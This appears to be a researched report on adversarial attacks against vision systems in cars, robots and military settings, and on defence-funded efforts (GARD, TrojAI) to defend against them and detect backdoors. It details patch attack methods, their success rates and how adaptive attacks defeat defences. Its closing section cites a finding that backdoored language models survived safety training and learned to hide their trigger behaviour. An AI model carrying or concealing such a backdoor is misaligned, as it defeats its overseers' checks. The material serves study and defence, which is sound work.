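where M is a mask that confines the pattern to a few patches shaped like graffiti. The first term keeps the pattern faint, and the second, NPS, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The third measures how far the classifier f is from giving the label the attacker wants, y*. It is an average over the photographs xᵢ, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit each view.

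The attack was white-box, against two classifiers that the researchers had built. The first sorted pictures into 17 types of American road sign with 91% accuracy. In the laboratory test, it labelled the sign with stickers "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60°. The researchers then mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 32 km/h. The classifier gave the same wrong label to 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the intended wrong label to 80% of the stationary pictures and 87.5% of the frames.

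Some of these successes were narrow. From 1.5 metres away at 45°, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The car in the experiment only carried the phone. The researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it, which a car's software would have to do itself. When they cropped more or less at random, the share of pictures given the intended label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, though 90% and 100% were still mislabelled.

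### From classifiers to detectors

A few months later Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. Lu and colleagues attributed this to cropping. A detector has to draw its own box around a sign and never draws it exactly right, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels the sign. The hand-cropped pictures were also only 32 pixels square, which may have left the attacker fewer pixels to change. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a pattern that could fool a detector, but that one might exist.

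Within a year, members of the stop-sign team had attacked an object detector, YOLO v2, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Song, Eykholt and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 scores 1,805 candidate boxes in each picture. The team's pattern had to push the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in every box, so they moved and turned the sign at random while computing the pattern. Indoors, the detector missed the sign in about 85% of video frames. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers. When the team ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN as a black-box test, the stickers worked outdoors in only 18.9% of frames.

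*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN. Its pattern covers only the red part of a stop sign, so a person can still read the word. In a car park test at 8 to 24 km/h, the detector recognised a real stop sign in every frame, but recognised the three altered signs beside it in only one of 1,217 frames. One of the signs that Faster R-CNN never recognised was less effective against seven other detectors, each of which identified it as a stop sign in at least 12 of 15 photographs.

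By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that an attacker with a copy of a detector could fool it, despite earlier claims that detectors were immune. It was much less certain whether a pattern would work on a detector unknown to the attacker.

### Fake signs, a turtle and a Tesla

At Princeton, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, started from images other than traffic signs, such as company logos and blank discs with a coloured heart or the words "Hello, World!" on them. The team put posters on a pole two metres up and drove towards them from 25 metres away at 16 km/h. The system gave the custom discs the chosen traffic sign label in 96.5% of the frames where it found a sign, and the logos in 52.5%. Prateek Mittal and Mung Chiang, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the Army-funded SCRAMBLE project.

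The discs fooled a second classifier 97.7% of the time, but this is weaker evidence for black-box attacks than it looks, because the figure comes from the better of two signs and both classifiers were trained on the same pictures. In the group's computer tests, which used many more discs, only 3.3% also fooled the second classifier. The group also printed signs under ridged plastic lenses, like postcards that change when tilted, so that a driver and a lower-mounted camera would see different signs. It photographed these signs indoors from 1.9 metres.

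A solid object has to fool a network from every side. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and colleagues (2017) chose colours that fooled a classifier on average across simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, then 3D-printed a turtle in those colours. They took 100 photographs while walking around it. Inception-v3, a general image classifier that they had full access to, labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in 2. The researchers picked the rifle label at random, though the turtle is now often mentioned in talks about weapons. Their other object was a baseball that the classifier usually labelled an espresso.

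The Tesla experiment is the only one from this period that shows a whole car going the wrong way. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put stickers on the road, and a Model S under Autopilot moved into the oncoming lane (Tencent Keen Security Lab, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). They also triggered the wipers by showing an image on a television in front of the windscreen. They had root access to the Autopilot computer, meaning complete control of its software, according to the abstract of their full paper, which Schneier reprinted in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. This let them study the system from inside, though the sticker attack did not require hacking the car.

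Tesla replied that a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should be ready to do so. That answer is fair only for a vehicle with an attentive driver.

| Experiment | Model attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Distance and angle | Success | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Road sign classifier | White-box | 1.5–12 m, 0–60°; then a drive from about 75 m | 100% of photographs, 84.8% of frames | Classifier, hand-cropped pictures |
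| Song and colleagues | YOLO v2 | White-box | From 9 m until out of view | 85% of frames indoors, 64–73% outdoors | Detector alone |
| *ShapeShifter* | Faster R-CNN | White-box | 1.5–12 m, 0–60°; then a drive from about 60 m | 73–93% of photographs, over 99% of frames | Detector alone |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Road sign classifiers | White-box and black-box | Drive from 25 m | 33–98% of frames with a detected sign | Detector and classifier, no vehicle control |
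| Athalye and colleagues, turtle | Inception-v3 | White-box | All round, no fixed distances | 82% of photographs | Classifier |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla Autopilot, 2018 software | Root access | Stickers on the road surface | Car changed lane; no rate given | Whole car |

### The same patterns on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported a successful black-box attack on a commercial sign reader in road conditions. Five years later, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test such attacks on several makes of car side by side. The team borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands. They rebuilt the three published attacks that seemed most likely to transfer, including the 2017 stop-sign method, and computed the patterns on two publicly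 available detectors.

The tests took place in sunshine on the roof of a car park, with the cars approaching the sign at 8 km/h from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and stand-in detector. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for black-box transfer in the original papers.

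Both successful combinations fooled the same car's stop-sign reader, each in all three runs. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, whose reported transfer rate between academic models was only 18.9%. Their method therefore worked on a commercial product seven years later and without inside knowledge, but on only one of the two tested products that read stop signs. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars.

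Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because they tested only one model per brand but counted every car those brands sold. Their study is still the best evidence on ordinary cars. The early finding that a printed pattern can work at different distances and angles has held up, but patterns made for one network have worked on others less often than expected.

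### From a misread frame to a moving vehicle

Cars can store signs they have already detected, which may partly explain why a pattern that fools a network can fail to fool a car. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the camera might otherwise detect the sign.

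Suppose a car checks for a sign 20 times on its approach, and a hiding pattern works 90% of the time, independently at each check. If the car takes a majority vote, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, the pattern will almost always succeed. If the car stores the sign after a single detection, the pattern must work all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same rule makes fake signs more effective, because a poster that fools the car only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of doing so at least once. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would be less extreme, but storing a sign after one detection would still make signs harder to hide and easier to fake. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some white-box hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

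Differences between the manufacturers' networks probably explain the road results better than memory does. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory.

Other parts of a vehicle's software can also compensate for an error. A car with a detailed map can look up where the stop signs are and which lanes carry oncoming traffic. The Tesla chose its lane by camera recognition alone. According to Tencent's paper, quoted by Boing Boing (2019), a car with information that the false lane led into the oncoming lane should have ignored it. Maps are less useful for temporary signs and of little use on unsurveyed tracks.

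Extra sensors help against some attacks more than others. Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, can register a solid obstacle even when the camera network mislabels it. It can't do much about a flat sticker that makes the network misread "stop" as "speed limit 45". Sitawarin and colleagues noted that only the camera can read a sign. They added that other sensors might show that the reading makes no sense, but left that problem for later work. Planning rules add another check, since a car that always gives way to crossing traffic may avoid a collision even after it misses a stop sign.

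*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection did not change a complete driving system's behavior. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues on patches on the road surface that could make a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane before a driver had time to react. The difference is plausible because a lane-keeping system steers continuously using camera images, so each error moves the car a little, whereas a missed sign matters only if the system fails to detect it during the whole approach.

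Some newer designs use an end-to-end planner, a network that turns camera images more or less directly into a path, which leaves fewer separate stages in which to catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against several such planners on recorded drives. On one recording, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. One and two collisions in six scenes would give those figures, so the doubling may rest on very few cases. The result across all the recordings is more persuasive, with one planner's share of scenes with an unsafe time to collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8%. On the single recording, the patches never sent a car off the road or the wrong way. A recording also cannot show whether a real car would have recovered a second later.

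*Beyond Crash* (2026) keeps the pattern in the target's view by mounting it on another vehicle. The attacker drives ahead of the target with a phone screen on the rear and tries to lead the target to a destination the attacker has chosen. Most of the testing was in simulation. The physical test used a Donkey Car, a hobbyist's model car with a single camera and a Raspberry Pi computer, which is much smaller and simpler than a truck.

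### Lidar and distance measurement

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, lists work on making obstacles disappear from lidar data, using arbitrary objects to mislead lidar networks, and planting backdoors in lidar detectors. Its title describes attacks on multi-sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as an "emerging threat". Fusion protects a vehicle best when the sensors fail for unrelated reasons, so an attacker who can disturb two of them at once removes much of that protection.

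In August 2026 a group from Munich presented an attack on both cameras and lidar. The attacker puts a special tape over the sensor itself (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Both sensors are on the outside of the car, where a passer-by could reach them. A military vehicle with a crew or a guard would be much harder for an enemy to reach, though perhaps a small robot left alone overnight would not.

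Cameras can also mislead a vehicle about distance. Many robots estimate depth by matching each point in one camera's picture with the same point in a second camera's. Repeated stripes make that matching ambiguous. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes interfere with both conventional algorithms and trained models for judging depth. An attacker could use them to make a vehicle swerve or hit something.

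### Robots that act on what a network sees

The strongest recent results concern robot arms. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs the robot's movements. The basic design has no map and no separate planner with its own rules, so the network's errors pass directly to the motors.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a test on a real industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, a freely available model. The researchers printed a patch 18 cm square and fixed it in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The arm often failed without the patch too, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it.

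*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a patch that makes a robot perform an action chosen by the attacker. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the white-box version made the robot fail every time. The black-box version caused failure in 86.0% of trials with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. The robot also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the pattern itself accounts for roughly half of the black-box failure rate. In a demonstration on a real arm, the robot stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

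Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compute a patch without needing to know the model's architecture or the type of robot arm. The patch disturbs the match between the model's internal representations of the picture and of the instruction. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead describes a textured ball three centimetres across that disrupts a robot's work on a range of tasks when placed nearby.

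All of these tests used research models, usually at close range with the camera in a known position. They show what happens when an unprotected network directly controls a machine. A military robot built the same way would probably have the same weakness, but one with independent checks on its movements might not.

### From the road sign to the tank

The best-known military version of the road-sign example comes from Hava Siegelmann, who started DARPA's GARD programme while on assignment from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In an interview with Dina Temple-Raston, carried by the public radio station KRWG, Siegelmann described a sticker that makes a vision system read a tank as an ambulance, so that "immediately, we open the gates to let the ambulance go in." Siegelmann told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that a system could also mistake a tank covered in tiny pictures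 of cows for a herd. When Siegelmann showed DARPA colleagues an example that has not become public, they "all started screaming that the room was not secure enough".

Others also go from road signs to military threats, some more carefully than others. Somesh Jha, who co-wrote the 2015 paper from the Army's cyber alliance, explained the problem through stop signs before turning to military adversaries, but told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that such attacks were "largely theoretical now". Alhajjar wrote in a 2022 conference paper for the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, that a few pieces of tape can make autonomous vehicles swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign. Tencent's test supports the claim about swerving, but none of the stop-sign experiments described here let a vehicle drive itself past an altered sign, so they do not support the claim about speeding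 through one.

Getting the tank through the gate is harder than it sounds because the attacker needs one particular wrong label. *ShapeShifter* had full access to the detector it attacked, and its "sports ball" sign kept the detector from seeing a stop sign in 93% of photographs, but was labelled "sports ball" in only 40%. The enemy would also have to fool a network he has probably never seen, and the production-car tests suggest that this usually fails. A tank is heavier and louder than an ambulance, so a sentry or even a crude second sensor would detect it. An enemy could also get through the gate by stealing an ambulance.

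How well the sticker works depends largely on the rule that controls the gate. If the gate opens the first time the system detects an ambulance, the attacker needs to succeed only once, as with a fake road sign. The sticker is almost useless if the gate opens only after ten seconds of steady identification and a guard's approval.

In other respects the battlefield is worse for the defender than the road. Enemy tanks move, so the defender can't check them against a map as it could a stop sign. An army may also gain far more from confusing a drone than a prankster would from confusing a car, and it can test hundreds of patterns on captured equipment. The evidence applies much better to hiding a truck from a drone with one camera, where any wrong label will do, than to passing a tank off as an ambulance. In a fairly similar civilian case, Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras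 Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) reports that a patterned wrap stopped cameras from Flock, a company that sells number-plate readers, from recognising a car.

Song and colleagues found that their patterns failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle hid the fine detail. The published road tests took place at up to about 75 metres, and most of the photographs came from within 12 metres. In images from a drone several hundred metres up, a vehicle might occupy so few pixels that the pattern would have to cover all of it.

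RAND, the American policy research institute, argues that the Defense Department should judge attacks by whether an opponent could carry them out in an operation and what they would achieve. It complains that researchers who devise new attacks often ignore these criteria. By that standard, Siegelmann's tank is a poor guide to which attack to expect first, though it is useful for explaining the weakness to a general.

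### The driverless fleets of 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly traced an accident or attack involving the large driverless fleets of 2026 to an adversarial object. This doesn't prove that none has occurred, because to identify the cause an investigator would need the car's software version and either the object or footage good enough to reconstruct it. If the object was a sticker and someone peeled it off before the investigation, the crash would look like an ordinary perception failure.

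Lists of incidents can also overstate the number of real incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI, includes a news story about the 2017 stop-sign experiment, in which no vehicle malfunctioned. A count made without reading the entries would therefore include a laboratory study as an incident.

People interfere with driverless cars by simpler means than fooling a neural network. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver repeatedly stopped Waymo's cars in the autumn of 2026 by pulling in front of them and setting out orange traffic cones. The cars stayed where they were because their software treats cones as marking a closed area. The man needed no access to the network, printed pattern or knowledge of machine learning. The cars had identified the cones correctly,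 and he was exploiting a planning rule, so they would have stopped even if nobody could fool their network.

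## What defence-funded tests of protective methods found

DARPA invited proposals for GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, in February 2019. At the time, when researchers published a defence, others would soon publish an attack that got round it. Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the programme from Hava Siegelmann shortly before work began. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative interview, Draper said GARD had about 15 partners and was the largest project of its kind that he knew of. Universities wrote most of the defensive algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing.

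### GARD's plan and its targets

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), divides 48 months of work into three phases. One group of teams would study why networks are vulnerable and how far they can be protected. Another would build defences against broad classes of attack, covering still images and either sound or video. A single separate team would build the test bed, and DARPA barred it from also developing defences so that no team would evaluate its own. The teams could use only published attacks, because DARPA ruled that inventing new ones was out of scope.

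DARPA based its two main scores on four measurements of accuracy. N is the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one. Then

defence figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises its accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new defence raises it to 66%. The new defence recovers 56 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, which gives a figure of merit of 0.7. It recovers 2.8 times as many points as the existing defence. That would have met DARPA's second-phase targets for images, which were a figure of merit of 0.7 and twice the recovery of an existing defence. By the end of the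 programme, DARPA wanted a figure of merit of 0.95 for images, sound and video. It also wanted three times the recovery of an existing defence for images, and 100 times for sound and video.

The last target, a 100-fold improvement, is possible only if existing defences recover no more than 1% of the lost accuracy, so DARPA must have expected existing defences for sound and video to be almost useless. Neither formula includes the accuracy that a defence loses when there is no attack, though DARPA also planned to look at false alarms, computing and energy use.

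DARPA's public page for the GARD programme lists the tools the teams produced but gives no final scores. The programme's targets are therefore evidence of what DARPA hoped for. The measured results below come from individual papers and from a sister programme on backdoors.

### Adversarial training

The existing defence that DARPA had in mind for its comparison was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it the right answers. They look for weights θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures x, of

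max J(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where J is again the network's error and y the correct label. The inner step plays the attacker, who looks for the worst change within the limit, and the outer step adjusts the weights to cope with it.

DARPA considered this method powerful because it works regardless of which algorithm the attacker uses, as long as the changes stay within the limit. But it is slow, and it protects only against the kind of change the developers chose, so a model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a sticker. It also doesn't prove that the model will resist every change within the limit, because developers can only search for the worst change and may miss it.

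*ARMOR++* (2026) reports tests of a network that detects deepfakes (fabricated images). Its developers used adversarial training, altering half the pictures in each training batch by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale. They took ten attack steps for each altered picture, so training needed roughly six times as much computing as usual. The detector was right on 94.6% of unaltered pictures. The best standard attack fooled it 6.1% of the time, and a new attack 19.8%, although the attackers had no access to the model and hadn't adapted the new attack to the defence. Adversarial training clearly helped, but the new attack succeeded more than three times as often as the standard one.

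### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness uses a proof, rather than a search for attacks, to show that no change within a given limit can alter a classifier's label. The linear classifier in the first section had 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and the truck scored +0.4. Changing each input by at most ε can move the score by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, so no change below 0.04 per input can alter the label. This proof applies only to that picture and that limit.

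Deep networks are too complicated for such a simple sum, but engineers can get a certificate by a method called randomised smoothing. It works by vote:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the picture and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common label. Suppose 930 copies come out as "truck".
3. Allow for luck in the sampling. With 930 votes out of 1,000, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 90%.
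4. Calculate the certified distance, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

As long as an attacker's changes, squared, added up and square-rooted, come to less than 0.32, the vote will still favour "truck".

That allowance is small. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so an attacker who changes them all equally reaches the limit at about 0.0008 each, a fifth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can hold. Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of 1.73. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even a one-pixel sticker, and protection against patches needs a different proof.

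Doubling the noise level σ to 0.5 would double the certified distance if the vote stayed the same, but noisier pictures are also harder for the network to label. If the share of votes for "truck" fell to 75%, the certified distance would be 0.34, hardly any gain. A camera taking 30 frames a second would also need 30,000 runs of the network every second. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if most of the noisy copies are labelled "bus", it would certify the wrong label.

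### Checking the scene, the sensors and the input

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and look for evidence of tampering. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, checked whether a detected object fitted the rest of the scene. A stop sign usually stands near a junction, with a stop line or a crossing, and a speed limit sign usually doesn't. If a detector reports a speed limit sign in the middle of a junction, it may have been deceived.

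A team from UC Riverside and the Army Research Laboratory added a second network to a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN. For each region of an image, this network builds a profile of the region's appearance and its relation to other regions and to the whole scene. Each object class also has its own autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the profiles normal for that class. When the detector labels a region "speed limit", the system passes the region's profile to the speed limit autoencoder. If the autoencoder rebuilds the profile badly, the system raises an alarm.

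Li and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered region gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across six kinds of attack and two sets of photographs, their method scored between 0.87 and 0.99, while an older method that ignores context scored between 0.54 and 0.78. The often-quoted improvement of "over 20%" comes from this comparison.

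Context does not deserve all the credit. A version of the system without the explicit relations between regions already scored 0.81 to 0.98, and adding them improved the results by at most about 8%. (The simpler version does pick up some of the surroundings, because each region's features draw on a wide area of the picture.)

The team also tried 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had misread. When set to flag one clean region in 1,000 by mistake, the system caught 54% of the signs. At one in 100 it caught 74%, and at one in ten it caught 93%. The older method caught none at the first two settings and 8% at the last. These are good results for a laboratory, but at the strictest setting, a detector that examines 100 regions per frame at ten frames a second would give about one false alarm every second. The researchers added the stickers to the pictures digitally, so the test did not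 include the effects of printing, glare or distance.

The attacks in the test targeted only the object detector. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, one of the Riverside researchers, later designed attacks that take context into account. He explained in Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* that an attacker would probably have to change other parts of the scene as well. The attacker would not need to in Siegelmann's example, where a tank at a gate is mistaken for an ambulance, because an ambulance at a gate is normal. War also puts real objects in unusual places, so a system trained on everyday photographs might raise a false alarm about a real tank in a supermarket car park.

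A related defence compares readings from different sensors. DARPA gave $2.7 million to a team under Somesh Jha at Wisconsin that included Nicolas Papernot and Atul Prakash, one of the researchers behind the stickered stop sign. *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (Barncard, 2020) gives Jha's example of a camera that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit. Lidar can still detect the sign's octagonal shape, and satellite positioning may show that the vehicle is at a junction. Both would be evidence that the camera is wrong. The method doesn't guarantee protection and requires extra hardware. It can also make a system too rigid, and Jha gave the example of an algorithm that labels every object a cat, which is very hard to attack but useless.

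Input cleaning is the least demanding defence because it needs little computing and no retraining. Feature squeezing, the older method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture, smooths it, and checks whether the network's answer changes. Other methods blur the picture or resize it at random. Input cleaning does not guarantee protection, and blurring can remove the few pixels that show a distant vehicle. In the deepfake tests, the new attack succeeded 27.6% of the time against a detector protected by random resizing, more often than against one protected by adversarial training.

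### Why published defences fell

A defence can pass a test because the test was too easy. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the picture to the network. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard attack then has no direction to follow, and the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when calculating the gradient, takes larger steps, and fools the model.

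An attacker can also design an attack around an alarm that flags suspicious pictures. He adds the alarm score to the quantity he is trying to minimise, then searches for a picture that gets the wrong label without setting off the alarm. An attack designed around a defence is called adaptive. A test without an adaptive attack mostly measures how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

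Defences have done poorly in these tests. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen more defences, each of which had come with its own evaluation. The researchers read each paper for likely weaknesses, studied the code, and designed an attack for that defence. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, not just the ones that failed. They concluded that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

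*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack on a defence whose paper a leading security conference had accepted. The attack, built with help from a language model, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time. However, it allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness scale, which a person could see.

GARD's restriction to published attacks is hard to reconcile with this lesson. DARPA expected the test team to add new attacks as they appeared and adapt them to conditions such as physical objects or black-box access. Tailoring an attack to a particular defence takes more work than this, and is sometimes hard to distinguish from inventing a new attack.

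### The tools GARD left behind

GARD's most visible products were tools for better tests. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of these tools, two of which are programs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD, gives developers ready-made attacks and defences. Armory, the test bed, uses the library to run repeatable tests of a defended model against a set of attacks and scenarios. Draper wanted Armory to help people test systems they had bought as well as systems they had built.

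Researchers also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches. Google contributed a collection of "test dummies", which are defences it knew to be broken, each based on a common idea. Researchers can use them to practise finding the fault before they trust their own work.

Draper did not expect any defence to stay unbeaten. He hoped everyone would use the same toolbox, so that a new defence could spread quickly after a new attack. He also admitted that practice had got ahead of theory and, like NIST, compared the field unfavourably with cryptography.

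The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI across the Defense Department. This transition came about five years after the call for proposals. It was not fielding, because the office received tools that other parts of the department could adapt, and DefenseScoop names no vehicle or weapon that used them. IBM and Two Six were to maintain the public versions.

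### Were the image changes too small?

Critics say this research concentrates on changes too faint to make outside a computer. An enemy who could alter individual pixels inside a drone's camera would have better ways to disable the drone.

DARPA made much the same complaint in its 2019 call, criticising "simplistic measures" of robustness and describing physical attacks as "of prime importance to real systems". It required at least one physical test in each phase. Turek later gave examples of both kinds of attack, noise added to sensor data and a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, and said that GARD had built defences against both. Draper replied that attacks had already moved beyond laboratory pictures, citing criminals who had tricked a commercial program that used machine learning to detect malware.

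These replies answer the charge that GARD ignored physical attacks, but they don't show how well its defences worked against such attacks. DARPA would have to publish the scores to show that. DARPA also excluded military data sets and attacks on military systems, on the grounds that GARD was basic research, so even good scores would not have shown whether a defence worked on a reconnaissance drone.

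Tests with tiny changes are useful because they set a precise limit that makes methods easy to compare. But success in these tests doesn't carry over to stickers, as the certificate example shows, and a defence built for stickers may fail against faint noise. A buyer therefore needs a test of the attack he expects. David Danks of Carnegie Mellon, whom Route Fifty quotes, worries less about a machine making a wrong decision than about deceived machines giving people a false picture of the situation.

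### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, issued the call for TrojAI, its parallel programme on backdoors, in May 2019. At about that time, Mike Wolmetz of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped run the tests, described backdoors as "easy to insert" and "often impossible to detect". TrojAI's results are much better documented than GARD's, thanks to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

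TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from someone else and has to decide whether to trust it. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, they released some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that teams could build detectors. The teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden models using offline machines and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST held back a separate set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the hidden test.

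The two most effective methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model malfunction on many inputs. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some of the rounds.

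| Task of the tested models | Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Detecting objects | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting objects | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Steering through a simulated maze | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
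| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Wolmetz was too pessimistic about models of the kind in these rounds. But the scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, in several ways. Half of the test models had backdoors, far more than a buyer should expect. In TrojAI's tests, a detector that caught 90% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would be right about nine out of ten models it flagged. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would be right about fewer than one in 100.

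Several detectors also did well on the image classifiers of the round they were built for and poorly on those of neighbouring rounds, although some later entries generalised better. Many were sensitive to details such as how fast the developers had trained the model. The perfect score on language models came from only twelve models, some of them clean, and the backdoors in the others worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the four best detectors on a set with less reliable backdoors, the worst of them did little better than guessing. An attacker who can show a trigger to many drones might accept one that works only half the time.

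One experiment came close to the military concern with vehicles. The testers trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle while other objects moved around. When those objects moved into a set formation, such as flanking the robot or following behind it, the robot drove at the obstacle instead. The trigger was the way the other objects moved, so nobody had to put a sticker on anything.

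In its second phase, TrojAI took up the problem of removing backdoors. Its main score multiplied the proportion of the attack a method removed by the proportion of normal performance it kept. On image classifiers, a method from SRI International cut the attack's success rate to 7% while keeping 96% accuracy on clean pictures. SRI had trained the method on 288 other models, half of them with known backdoors, and a buyer would rarely have such a collection. On language models, the best score was only 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's example code got 0.45. Such a modest entry could score this well because the formula gave full marks for attack removal on clean models.

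Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans is still an unsolved problem. They also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can also exploit these shortcuts, which cause many of the detectors' false alarms. TrojAI showed that backdoors are practical to plant and often possible to find, but when the programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

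### Newer models and agents

TrojAI's largest models had nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme did not cover. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search for. In one study they cite, ordinary safety training failed to remove planted behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

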